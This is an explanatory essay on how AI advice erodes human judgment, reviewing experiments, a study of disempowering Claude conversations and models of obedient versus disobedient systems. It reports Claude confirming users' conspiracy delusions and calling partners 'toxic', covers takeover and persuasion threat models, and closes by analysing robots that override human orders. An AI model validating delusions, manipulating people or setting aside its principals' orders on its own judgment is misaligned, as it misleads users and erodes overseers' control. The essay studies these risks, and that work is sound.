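*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six hard questions about films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some people also had an AI assistant. The researchers deliberately chose small visual details that this assistant nearly always got wrong.

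In the first four experiments, people chose whether to ask the assistant. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
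| First | No | 36% | 6% |
| Second | No | 44% | 3% |
| Third | No | 17% | 1% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the last three experiments, unpaid people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with AI answered 9.2% correctly. So some people with AI must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out.

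Participants in the third experiment also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Among unpaid participants, the average was 30 without AI and 76 with it. Among paid participants, AI raised the average from 38 to 74.

Payment made people more careful with the assistant. In the fourth experiment, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. Gains were similar in the third and fifth experiments. But paid people with the assistant still declined to answer far less often than people without it.

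This cost them money in the fourth experiment. Paid participants without AI got 27% of the questions right and about 32% wrong, which works out at a loss of about 3 cents over six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and about 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents. The paid groups are the better test, because unpaid participants had nothing to lose by passing on the assistant's guess.

The researchers used wrong advice on purpose, which let them separate the effect of having an answer from the benefit of having a good one. If the assistant had usually been right, participants would have had good reason to stop saying "I don't know". But they weren't necessarily unreasonable to rely on it. Nobody had told them that it was bad at questions about films, and those who had found such assistants reliable on other subjects might have expected good answers here too.

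The experiments therefore can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the drop in people declining to answer is as large when the advice is usually right. Suppose a woman can answer 30 of 100 questions alone, and her assistant gets 95 right. If she accepts all its answers, she gains 65 right answers and makes five mistakes that she is probably confident about. The gain outweighs the mistakes in a film quiz, but it may not if the questions are about drug doses.

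### Accepting an answer without checking it

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator.

Their three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, when told that a notebook and a pen cost £11 together and that the notebook costs £10 more than the pen, many people say the pen costs £1, but it costs 50p. Participants could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

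In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people working alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

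The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the chatbot would probably have made the same mistake without it. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone didn't think, since they may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

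People did slightly better with this chatbot than without it, solving about 51% of the puzzles on average. If their behaviour stayed the same, they would match people working alone even if the chatbot were right only about 36% of the time. The experiment shows that people's accuracy came to depend heavily on the chatbot's, but it is not evidence that they are better off without AI.

In the third experiment, some people earned money for right answers and found out after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. Money and feedback raised accuracy by 15 percentage points when the chatbot was wrong, but by 22 points on a puzzle that everyone did without the chatbot. They therefore did not reduce how much less accurate people were with wrong advice than when working alone.

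People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to. This is another reason for hospitals to test candidates before putting them in charge of a powerful system.

### Giving up sooner

In the trials by Liu and colleagues, people who had used AI did worse once they lost it. Two of the trials tested fractions and the third tested reading comprehension. Some participants worked with a chatbot that already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After several problems, the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

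The table shows how people did on those last three problems.

| Trial | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could solve three without understanding fractions, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second trial based exclusions on a short test that everyone took at the start without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

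The loss in the second trial was mainly among people who had used the chatbot to get answers. They made up 61% of the AI group and solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern among programmers.

However, people chose how to use the chatbot. Those who had it but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. They can't have learned anything from a chatbot they didn't use, so they were probably more motivated or more able to begin with, even though the groups had done about equally well on the first short test. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

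Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI. Instant answers may make ordinary effort feel slow, and people who never struggle with a problem may not learn what they are capable of. The trials didn't test either explanation. People who copied answers also got less practice, and some may have been annoyed to lose the chatbot. No money was at stake, so skipping a problem is better evidence that people didn't want to continue than that they couldn't.

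The trials took about 15 minutes, and participants got the final problems immediately after losing access to the chatbot. Liu and colleagues therefore don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use.

### Beliefs, values and actions in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people's values change, using 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Film questions and fractions can't be used to test this.

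They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her beliefs by telling her the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her value judgment by pressing her to put economic needs first when she cares more about nature. Or it could distort her actions by writing a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

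Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment by itself. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation isn't disempowered under this definition. The loss matters if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately or to act on her values. The hospital director's ability to interpret an average would be such a skill.

The researchers used one Claude model to filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the remaining conversations' potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, and confirming a delusion counts as severe. For value judgments, the rating is severe if the user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI, and for actions, if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

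According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild cases were much more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

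These rates depend on how well a Claude model rates conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. In a million conversations, it would rate about 4,100 as moderate for beliefs and 770 as severe. If a tenth of the moderate cases were really severe, the number of severe cases would rise by about half. The number would fall if some of the cases rated severe were really moderate.

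In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that a conspiracy was following them. In others, it called someone's partner "toxic" or wrote messages to a partner that the user seemed to send unchanged. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

When Claude judged for people, it was usually because they had asked what to do or whether they were in the wrong, not because it had pushed them. This is a problem for a system that tries to give its principal what she wants, because she may want a verdict. A system that protected her judgment would help her work out what she thinks before offering a verdict.

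Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Thumbs-ups were less common than usual when users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that weren't theirs. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. A company that trains its AI on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse, although people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

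### Why potential is not harm

Sharma and colleagues distinguish the potential for disempowerment from actual harm by comparing an AI with a doctor. A doctor could easily disempower a patient, because she controls his treatment and much of what he knows about it, but she usually acts in his interest. Similarly, a man who asks Claude to write a difficult letter to his sister lets it choose his words, but the letter may still say exactly what he means.

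The researchers could not see users' values directly or find out what happened to users afterwards, so they looked in the conversations for signs that harm had occurred, such as users saying they regretted sending a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,100 and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600, but none of distorted value judgments.

These figures may be too low, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot. But they don't prove that Claude caused the harm. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it before he asked Claude. The study also didn't compare Claude's advice with what the same people would have heard from friends or found on the internet.

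Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential became more common in the conversations that users rated. Anthropic can't determine why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal matters with AI, or different people may have started giving ratings.

The study examined conversations one at a time, so it is a poor test of Mitelut and colleagues' worry that AI slowly changes what people want. In the case of the man whose assistant showed him burglary stories until he wanted to live in a gated community, each evening's conversation might look harmless. Researchers would see the change only by comparing his views over the year.

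### Evidence over weeks and months

To show that AI has caused a lasting loss of judgment, researchers would have to test AI users repeatedly over a long period while they work without it, and compare them with similar people who hadn't used it. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) recommends regular short tasks without AI as one way to separate changes in the person from changes in the system. Few studies come close to this design. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place in a single session.

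Longer trials mainly measure feelings. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes trials of three to twelve weeks in which participants answered questions about, for example, loneliness, intimacy and dependence on the chatbot. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a four-week trial with 981 people in which heavier chatbot use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. This link is hard to interpret because lonely people may choose to chat more. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that participants in long trials drop out, and may behave differently because they know researchers are recording their conversations.

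In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) studied problem-solving by surveying students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. But only 21, 36 and 23 people took part in the three surveys, and they weren't all the same people each time. The study had no comparison group without AI, and participants could use ChatGPT on the test problems. They solved 95% of the easiest problems and 48% of the hardest, a gap that reflects the problems' difficulty, not a decline over time. Hümmer and colleagues say that six months is too short to establish what happens to skills in the long run.

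The largest study is about mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses data from an online teaching platform to compare word problems, which a student can copy into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that require working with an interactive graph, which are much harder to hand over. If students had become lazier, they would probably have spent less time on both kinds. A drop in time spent only on word problems after ChatGPT came out suggests that AI is the cause.

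*PAUSE* draws on 3.2 million interactions over ten years. It reports that the time students spent on problems AI could easily solve fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, and that they did worse on later supervised questions. This is much stronger evidence than a small survey, partly because students can't easily use AI on a supervised test. The data cover ten years, but the researchers didn't necessarily follow any student for that long. The study measures how much mathematics students learned, so it is better evidence that they failed to acquire a skill than that they lost the ability to judge.

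Surveys taken at a single point in time are even weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 666 people in which heavier AI users scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. Using AI may have made them less critical, or people who dislike checking things may use AI more. The report calls research on this subject "nascent".

The long-term effects may also depend on how people use AI. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes a study in which Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players' use of AI feedback over time. Whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use it.

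A group of hospitals could run a more direct test. It could give 200 managers unfamiliar cases to judge without AI, including some with too little information for anyone to answer. A randomly chosen half would then use an AI assistant for a year while the others worked as before, and everyone would take a similar test at the end, again without AI. If the managers who had used AI were now less willing to say "I don't know", that would be good evidence of a lasting change in their judgment.

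## What a fully obedient superhuman system would amplify

A superhuman system that obeyed every order would amplify its principal's bad decisions as well as the good ones, because it would carry out both faster and on a larger scale than any human staff could.

Suppose a fault freezes the gauges on twelve reservoirs, and the manager of the water company wrongly believes they are nearly full. A storm is coming, so the manager orders the system to release half the water. Human crews sent to open the gates would see the low waterline and phone the office. An obedient system opens all the gates within seconds, and the region runs short of water. The manager's aim was sound, and anyone with that aim would withdraw the order on learning that the reservoirs were low. Mistaken beliefs are therefore the easiest fault to correct, if the person giving the orders learns the truth in time.

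Short-sighted aims are harder to correct. If the manager wants low bills this year and cares little about later years, an obedient system will find every repair the company can put off. Pipes start to burst three years later, and the manager may have known they would.

Aims can also conflict. A mayor might order lower bus fares on Monday and a balanced transport budget on Friday. Officials would probably ask which mattered more. An obedient system would lower the fares and cut routes to pay for them, although the mayor never considered whether cheaper fares were worth losing buses. More information can show the mayor that the orders conflict, but the mayor still has to choose between them.

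Badly framed orders fail differently. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) points out that requests always leave something out, and that a competent person fills the gap from context or asks. A friend who gets it wrong brings hot coffee instead of iced, but an AI agent asked for coffee might buy a coffee plantation. A more capable system can make larger mistakes, but it is also better at guessing what people mean. An intent-aligned system would use that ability, but a strictly obedient one would not.

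Obedience does the most good when whoever directs the system has sound aims and good judgment. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 children a year, and a health minister who understands the evidence orders a vaccination campaign that would end it. If officials need three years to organise the campaign and an obedient system needs three months, the system saves 2,750 more lives. Any safeguard that slows the minister down would mean more deaths.

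### The friction that stops bad orders

Many bad orders now fail because they are expensive or slow to carry out, or because somebody objects. When a hospital director orders shorter average waits, the finance office asks who will pay for extra shifts. Writing a new schedule takes weeks, which gives people time to notice problems. A nurse may refuse to leave a man with chest pain waiting, even if she doesn't see the problem with targeting the average. An AI system that writes the schedule and directs patients itself removes most of these obstacles.

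*Alignment is not all you need* contrasts the machines of the industrial revolution, which amplified human output, with advanced AI, which might fully replace human workers. A mill owner with powerful looms still needed hundreds of people to come to work, and they could refuse.

The need to understand a system before using it is another obstacle. Christiano observes in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people who deploy AI today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI may take over this work too. A principal could then put a system in charge of something that no one in the organisation understands.

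Some developers try to preserve an AI's ability to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares this to the way people respect a doctor's or soldier's conscience even when it creates friction in an institution. A fully obedient system would not refuse such orders, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues worry about governments that no longer need soldiers.

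Knight Capital's router met almost no friction for 45 minutes. Friction is a crude safeguard, because it also delays useful work such as the health minister's vaccines. But nobody had to design it, so an organisation that removes it may not realise it has lost a safeguard.

### A small model of amplification

A simple formula can illustrate how capability, judgment and checking interact. The numbers are invented and don't describe any real system.

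Suppose an order is sound with probability q. A sound order brings a benefit b. An unsound one causes a loss l, unless somebody catches it first, which happens with probability c. A caught order brings neither benefit nor loss. Capability, k, multiplies everything. The average value of an order is then:

Value = k[qb − (1 − q)(1 − c)l]

Let b be 1 and l be 20, so one uncaught mistake cancels the gains from twenty sound orders. The table shows what happens as the other numbers change.

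| Share of orders that are sound (q) | Chance of catching an unsound one (c) | Capability (k) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | −5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | +5 |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.55 |

In the second row, 90 of every 100 orders are sound and produce a gain of 90. Ten are unsound, and the seven that nobody catches cause a loss of 140. The net loss is 50, or 0.5 per order. A tenfold increase in capability makes this loss ten times as large.

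Better checking or better advice would turn the loss into a gain. When 90% of orders are sound, people must catch more than 55% of the unsound ones for the system to do more good than harm. If they catch only 30%, more than about 93% of orders must be sound. With no checks, that threshold rises to just over 95%.

In this model, capability determines the size of the result, while checking and advice determine whether it is a gain or a loss. This holds only if benefits and losses grow at the same rate. If benefits grew in proportion to capability but losses grew with its square, because a large mistake is harder to contain, the average value of an order would turn negative once capability passed 2.25, even with 80% of unsound orders caught. At a capability of 10, each order would lose 31 on average. A principal who was safe with a weak system would then be dangerous with a strong one, even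 if neither the principal nor the checks had changed.

The formula also leaves out sound orders that a check blocks by mistake. If reviewers block every unsound order but also half the sound ones, the average value at a capability of 1 is 0.45, slightly less than under the imperfect check in the first row.

### Human values outside familiar conditions

The formula treats the principal's judgment as fixed, but it may get worse as the system becomes more capable. Wei Dai gave a reason to expect this in 2018. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs may mistake a panda for a gibbon after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. He came to think people probably judge sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and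 badly in many of the situations around it.

Even an aligned AI could push people outside that range. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral ideas couldn't keep up, or invent pleasures that they couldn't resist. While trying to find out what people most want, it might in effect search for cases in which their judgment fails. It might also sincerely offer them a moral argument that was persuasive but wrong. Dai accepted that new technology would cause some of these problems anyway, but thought AI would make them worse by speeding up technology more than people's understanding of how to handle it.

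A widow who has always believed that her grief is part of loving her husband may have no settled opinion when a system offers to remove it. If she says yes, an obedient system will remove the grief, and she won't miss it afterwards. It is hard to say whether the system served her values or exploited a gap in them.

Shah thought Dai's analogy was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick intuitions to fail badly in strange conditions, but people can also reason explicitly and notice that something is wrong. Such reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved, while image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to their training images. He also suggested researchers who improve safety step by step as AI advances could leave this problem for later.

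Dai replied that explicit reasoning might reach the right answer given time and friendly discussion, but it often goes wrong before then. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but they can also err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. He suggested that cults and conspiracy theories show what human persuaders can already do, and expected a more powerful persuader to be more effective.

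Christiano accepted that people behave badly in some situations, and that reasoning well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He still thought misaligned AI was more urgent. He suggested that an AI could take correction from an idealised version of its user, or from the user in safe conditions, instead of from a person under pressure. Dai thought this might help, but he doubted that even idealised people would be entirely safe.

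People may recognise a mistake in their values only after an obedient AI has acted on it. A gambler may see after a year away from the casino what he couldn't see at the table, but an AI that acted on his wishes at the table might already have sold his house. Another participant overlooked this delay when asking how human values could be wrong if they are the standard that AI is supposed to meet. The participant argued that if people can never recognise when their values fail, nobody can solve the problem, and if they can, an AI that understands people can too.

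Dai's argument is a good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't show how narrow the range of sensible judgment is. Shah is right that people have made great progress by reasoning, though some of the most important corrections, including the widespread rejection of slavery, took centuries. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how fast change happens. Shah's reply is persuasive if change is slow enough for people to discuss it and reverse their mistakes, but much less so if an obedient system can make a permanent change in an afternoon.

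A related doubt applies even in familiar conditions. Some philosophers think natural selection shaped certain human values in ways that give people no good reason to trust them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that anyone trying to align AI has to deal with this possibility, whichever theory of ethics they prefer.

### Rival principals

A careful principal may also have to compete with careless ones. Dai pointed out that people will have a strong incentive to use their AI systems to change other people's values. Developers can train a system to persuade fairly easily, because they can check whether the target now agrees. Training one to defend against persuasion is much harder, because nobody has a clear test that separates manipulation from useful information.

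People with simple, fixed beliefs might have the advantage in such a contest, because they are sure their values are correct and can tell their AI to block every message that might change them. People who think they still have something to learn can't do this without giving up the chance to learn it.

Christiano offered a reason for optimism. If AI systems with the wrong goals controlled 1% of the world's resources and people controlled the rest, people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. Each group could then copy whatever the AI systems did to gain influence, such as building factories or making investments, and decide later how to use the money. People would keep about 99% of the influence before knowing what they wanted to do with it. The argument also applies to a careful majority facing a few reckless people.

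Christiano didn't think this was strictly true, and he listed many ways it could fail. People with complicated ideas can't copy a strategy that depends on ideas being easy to spread. They may be unwilling to make threats, or to risk destroying something they care about, even if their rivals do. They also spend money on things other than influencing the future. If the 99% devoted only a tenth of their resources to influence and the 1% devoted everything, the 1% would end up with about 9% of the influence. But Christiano also noted that a large majority can often stop a minority from doing harm.

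Dai also saw a conflict between competing well and respecting the user's wishes. A system that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than a rival that doesn't. Christiano replied that he meant a system that makes money for its owner and ensures that she stays in control of it, not one that starts a car company because she has heard that cars are profitable. Dai suspected him of relying on narrow wishes when he argued that such a system would be safe and on much broader ones when he argued that it could compete.

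Competition can also favour careless principals by chance. Suppose ten careful firms grow by 5% a year. Ten reckless ones grow by 10%, but each has a 5% chance of collapsing every year. After ten years, about six reckless firms remain, and each is about 2.6 times its original size, compared with 1.6 times for the careful firms. The two groups have roughly equal resources, but the largest firms are all reckless. Their managers may credit their success to good judgment, and the four failures may have harmed many people outside the firms.

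In the discussion of *General alignment plus human values or alignment via human*, Dai predicted that less cautious people would be the first to let their AI systems merge their goals with others' to cooperate, and might force everyone else to follow. Shah agreed that this was plausible, but hoped that laws could prevent some of the worst outcomes and that AI systems which served their users would coordinate better than politicians do. Dai doubted that governments would act in time, since they had not stockpiled enough good masks before COVID. Neither offered strong evidence, but Dai's worry would hold even if only a few principals were reckless, as long as they gained an advantage that the others couldn't ignore.

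### A model of people and machines changing together

People may also become less likely to catch unsound orders if they lose practice. Suppose that, in the amplification formula, capability doubles every year while the chance of catching an unsound order starts at 80% and falls by five percentage points a year. The average value of an order rises from 0.5 to 1.6 after three years and is still 1.6 after four. It falls to zero after five years and to −6.4 after six, a bigger loss than all the earlier gains combined. An organisation that looked only at its results would see no warning for most of that time.

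*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes with equations in three variables. X is *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about new problems. Y is *crystallised intelligence*, the knowledge and skill people build up over time. Z is the capability of machines. X and Y use a scale like that of an IQ test, where 100 is average and most people score between 85 and 115.

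Without AI, reasoning and knowledge change each year as follows:

Change in X = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

Change in Y = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

Reasoning and knowledge each fade without support. They support each other because people need reasoning to learn new things and use what they already know when they reason. Reasoning settles at about 88 and knowledge at about 105, values the researchers chose to resemble a typical 60-year-old.

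AI can then strengthen or weaken any of the four links in these equations. Its influence depends on R, the ratio of machine capability to a combined score for human ability:

H = R⁴ ÷ (1 + R⁴)

At a ratio of 0.54, AI has 8% of its maximum influence, and at a ratio of 1 it has half.

The model represents harmful reliance on AI by letting AI weaken a link, such as the one through which reasoning builds knowledge, rather than by using a separate variable. People then learn less and, because they know less, reason less well. Machine capability partly depends on human ability in this model, so it falls too. But once R is above about 0.57, a drop in either knowledge or reasoning raises R, which strengthens AI's influence and weakens the link further.

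Helpful and harmful effects can also occur together. In one set of calculations, AI makes reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. The table shows the results for three strengths of the helpful effect, with the harmful effect increasing the rate of fading by up to half.

| Maximum strengthening of the link from reasoning to knowledge | Change in reasoning, in points | Change in knowledge, in points |
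|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 70% | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 120% | +2.3 | +12.2 |

People's knowledge and reasoning both decline if the helpful effect is weaker than the harmful one, each measured as a share of the link it changes. Both improve if the helpful effect is more than about 1.9 times as strong. In between, people know more but reason less well. These boundaries depend on the numbers chosen for the human equations and on the assumption that AI affects only these two links, but not on how capable the machines are.

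The model can also reach a tipping point. If AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge enough, a small further increase in machine capability removes the stable level where people's abilities had settled, and those abilities keep falling. Near that point, the typical time people take to recover from a setback rises from 28 years to 431 years, which is too slow for the change to be a good warning sign in practice.

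Jolakoski and colleagues chose the size and direction of AI's effects because they know of no long-term record from which to estimate them. The tipping point also depends on the share of knowledge people would keep without reasoning, which can't be determined from the data on ageing. In the main version, that share is 13%, and AI's maximum effect must be at least 1.23 times the size of the link it weakens. If the share is 30%, the minimum rises to 1.87 times.

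At the tipping point, the knowledge score is about 33, more than four standard deviations below average. It is hard to imagine a whole population of healthy adults scoring that low. In the equations, reasoning and knowledge can also rise and fall in a cycle of about 31 years. This happens only if AI makes knowledge harmful to reasoning, and reasoning scores never exceed 43 during the cycle. The equations allow these outcomes but don't show that they are likely.

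The analysis also stops when machines reach the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't show what a superhuman system would do.

### Would a superhuman adviser explain the danger?

A defender of capable AI can reply that nobody would build a superhuman system that silently obeyed foolish orders, because the system would explain the danger and the principal would change her mind. Shah described how this might work when an AI faces a choice that its user hasn't considered. The AI tells her the options, gives her true and useful information about their consequences, and asks her to decide. If it can predict that her answer will depend on the order of its questions, it asks how she wants them presented. If that doesn't settle the matter, it picks at random or takes an average. If there is no time to ask, it makes its best guess.

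According to the amplification formula, even a stubborn principal could benefit a great deal from an adviser. Suppose 90% of her orders are sound, and people catch 30% of the unsound ones. The adviser recognises 90% of the unsound orders and suggests a sound alternative to each one it recognises. If she follows at least 37% of these warnings, the average value of her orders is no longer negative. If she follows about 78%, it rises to 0.55.

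She is most likely to listen when the mistake is about a fact she can check and has no reason to deny. The water company's manager, for example, could send someone to look at a reservoir. She is less likely to listen when she has promised something in public, when the harm will come after she has left, or when she has already dismissed many warnings that day, as the Citigroup trader had. Even people with no such reason to ignore good advice may gain little from it, like the doctors in Goh and colleagues' experiment.

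Some dangers are also hard to explain to the people who have to act on them. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025), Dai argues that a solution is unlikely to be built into AI systems while the problem is obscure, difficult or in a blind spot of key decision makers. He thinks making such problems easier to understand is more important than working on them directly. A superhuman adviser might be very good at explaining them, but what it chose to leave out could determine what the principal concludes.

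Dai and Shah disagreed about whether a user could trust her own AI to help her judge arguments. Suppose a friend sends her an argument that a superhuman system designed to persuade her. Shah suggested that the user's AI could tell her that the argument looked one-sided and that a different one could have convinced her of the opposite, then ask whether she still wanted to read it. Dai answered that bad counterarguments can persuade people too, so an AI could attach this warning to almost every argument. A cautious user would then stop discussing such questions with other people, while an incautious one might believe whichever argument she read last.

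Shah thought misaligned AI was about a hundred times more likely than persuasion to cause a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, though he called his figures "very fake". Dai put the ratio at between one and five. Shah argued that a catastrophe from persuasion was unlikely because people would have to use AI to persuade one another, defences would have to fail, and the damage would have to be enormous. That is a fair reason to doubt that persuasion will end civilisation, but it is much less reassuring about ordinary institutions, where a single director with a persuasive adviser can do serious harm.

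A principal who believes everything the adviser tells her may do very well. In the same example, 99% of her orders would be sound, and their average value would rise to 0.85. But if the adviser also misunderstands what matters and talks her into replacing one in ten of her sound orders with an unsound one, she is back to ten unsound orders in every hundred and an average value of −0.5. Nine of those ten orders now come from the adviser's mistakes, which she has no way to detect.

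An adviser's persuasion has replaced the principal's judgment if an equally fluent argument for the wrong conclusion would have convinced her just as well. Shaw and Nave found that people often accept a chatbot's wrong answers, so a person's agreement with an adviser is weak evidence that she understands the issue.

Before giving a director a superhuman adviser, a hospital could test whether the director can tell its good advice from its bad. It could warn the director that some of the advice will be wrong, then have the system argue for the better option in ten past decisions with known results and for the worse option in ten others. A director who accepted the advice equally often in both sets would be adding nothing to the system's judgment. The board should then treat any plan the director approved as the system's decision and have somebody else check it.

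## When may a system set an order aside, and who decides?

A hospital director who can't tell good advice from bad may still be in charge, and may order the system to halve the average wait. If the system can foresee that following the order would harm patients, ignoring it might be better for them. Whether the system should ignore the order depends on how likely it is to be right and on whether anyone has given it the authority to decide. Researchers have studied the first condition mathematically.

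### A robot that can disobey

In a model by Milli and colleagues, a human gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The human and robot share a goal, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from her orders.

The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. For a hospital schedule, the features might include how long minor cases wait, how long seriously ill patients wait and how much overtime costs. Each weight is how much the human cares about that feature. She sometimes gives the wrong order, but she is less likely to make a serious mistake than a trivial one.

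The *autonomy advantage* is the extra value the robot achieves, on average, by acting on its own estimate instead of following the order. If the robot's schedule is worth 12 points and the ordered one is worth 9, the robot gains 3 points on that occasion. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero.

Suppose a robot has a correct model of the person giving it orders, including how often she makes mistakes. It uses each order as evidence to update its estimate of what she wants, then picks the action with the highest expected value. Obeying is always an option, so it disobeys only when another action has a higher expected value. It will sometimes be wrong, but on average it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys.

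Full obedience is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational, meaning that she always orders the best action for her goal. No other action could then serve her better, even if the robot isn't sure what she wants. If she makes mistakes, a robot can recognise them once it has seen enough of her orders, and it eventually obeys only when she is right.

The robot eventually gains the most from disobeying the least rational people, because their orders contain the most mistakes to correct. But their orders are also poor evidence of what they want, so the robot takes longer to learn when to disobey them.

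The model assumes that people's mistakes are random, but the hospital director misunderstands averages and will give the same kind of order every month. A robot that expected random mistakes would conclude that the director cares a great deal about the average, and each new order would make it more confident of this. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't err as their model assumes, and point to other research that allows for false beliefs.

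### When the robot's model is wrong

Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with wrong models of what people might care about. Robots whose models left out features that mattered to the human disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than if they had always obeyed.

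Suppose the director orders the system to keep one bay of beds empty overnight in case a patient arrives with an infectious disease. If the system's model covers waiting times and costs but not infection, the system can't explain the order, so it treats it as a mistake and fills the beds. If the model also covered something irrelevant, such as curtain colour, the system would have one more possible explanation for a strange order, and would learn in time that the colour doesn't matter.

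The robots in these simulations used a *maximum likelihood estimate*, choosing the weights that made the human's past orders most probable. This gives them two protections that the theoretically best robot lacks. They take the same actions even if they are wrong about how often the human makes mistakes, and they follow her first order if it would be best for at least one goal.

Milli and colleagues used this to design a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model could have explained each one individually. If the model often fails to explain them, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

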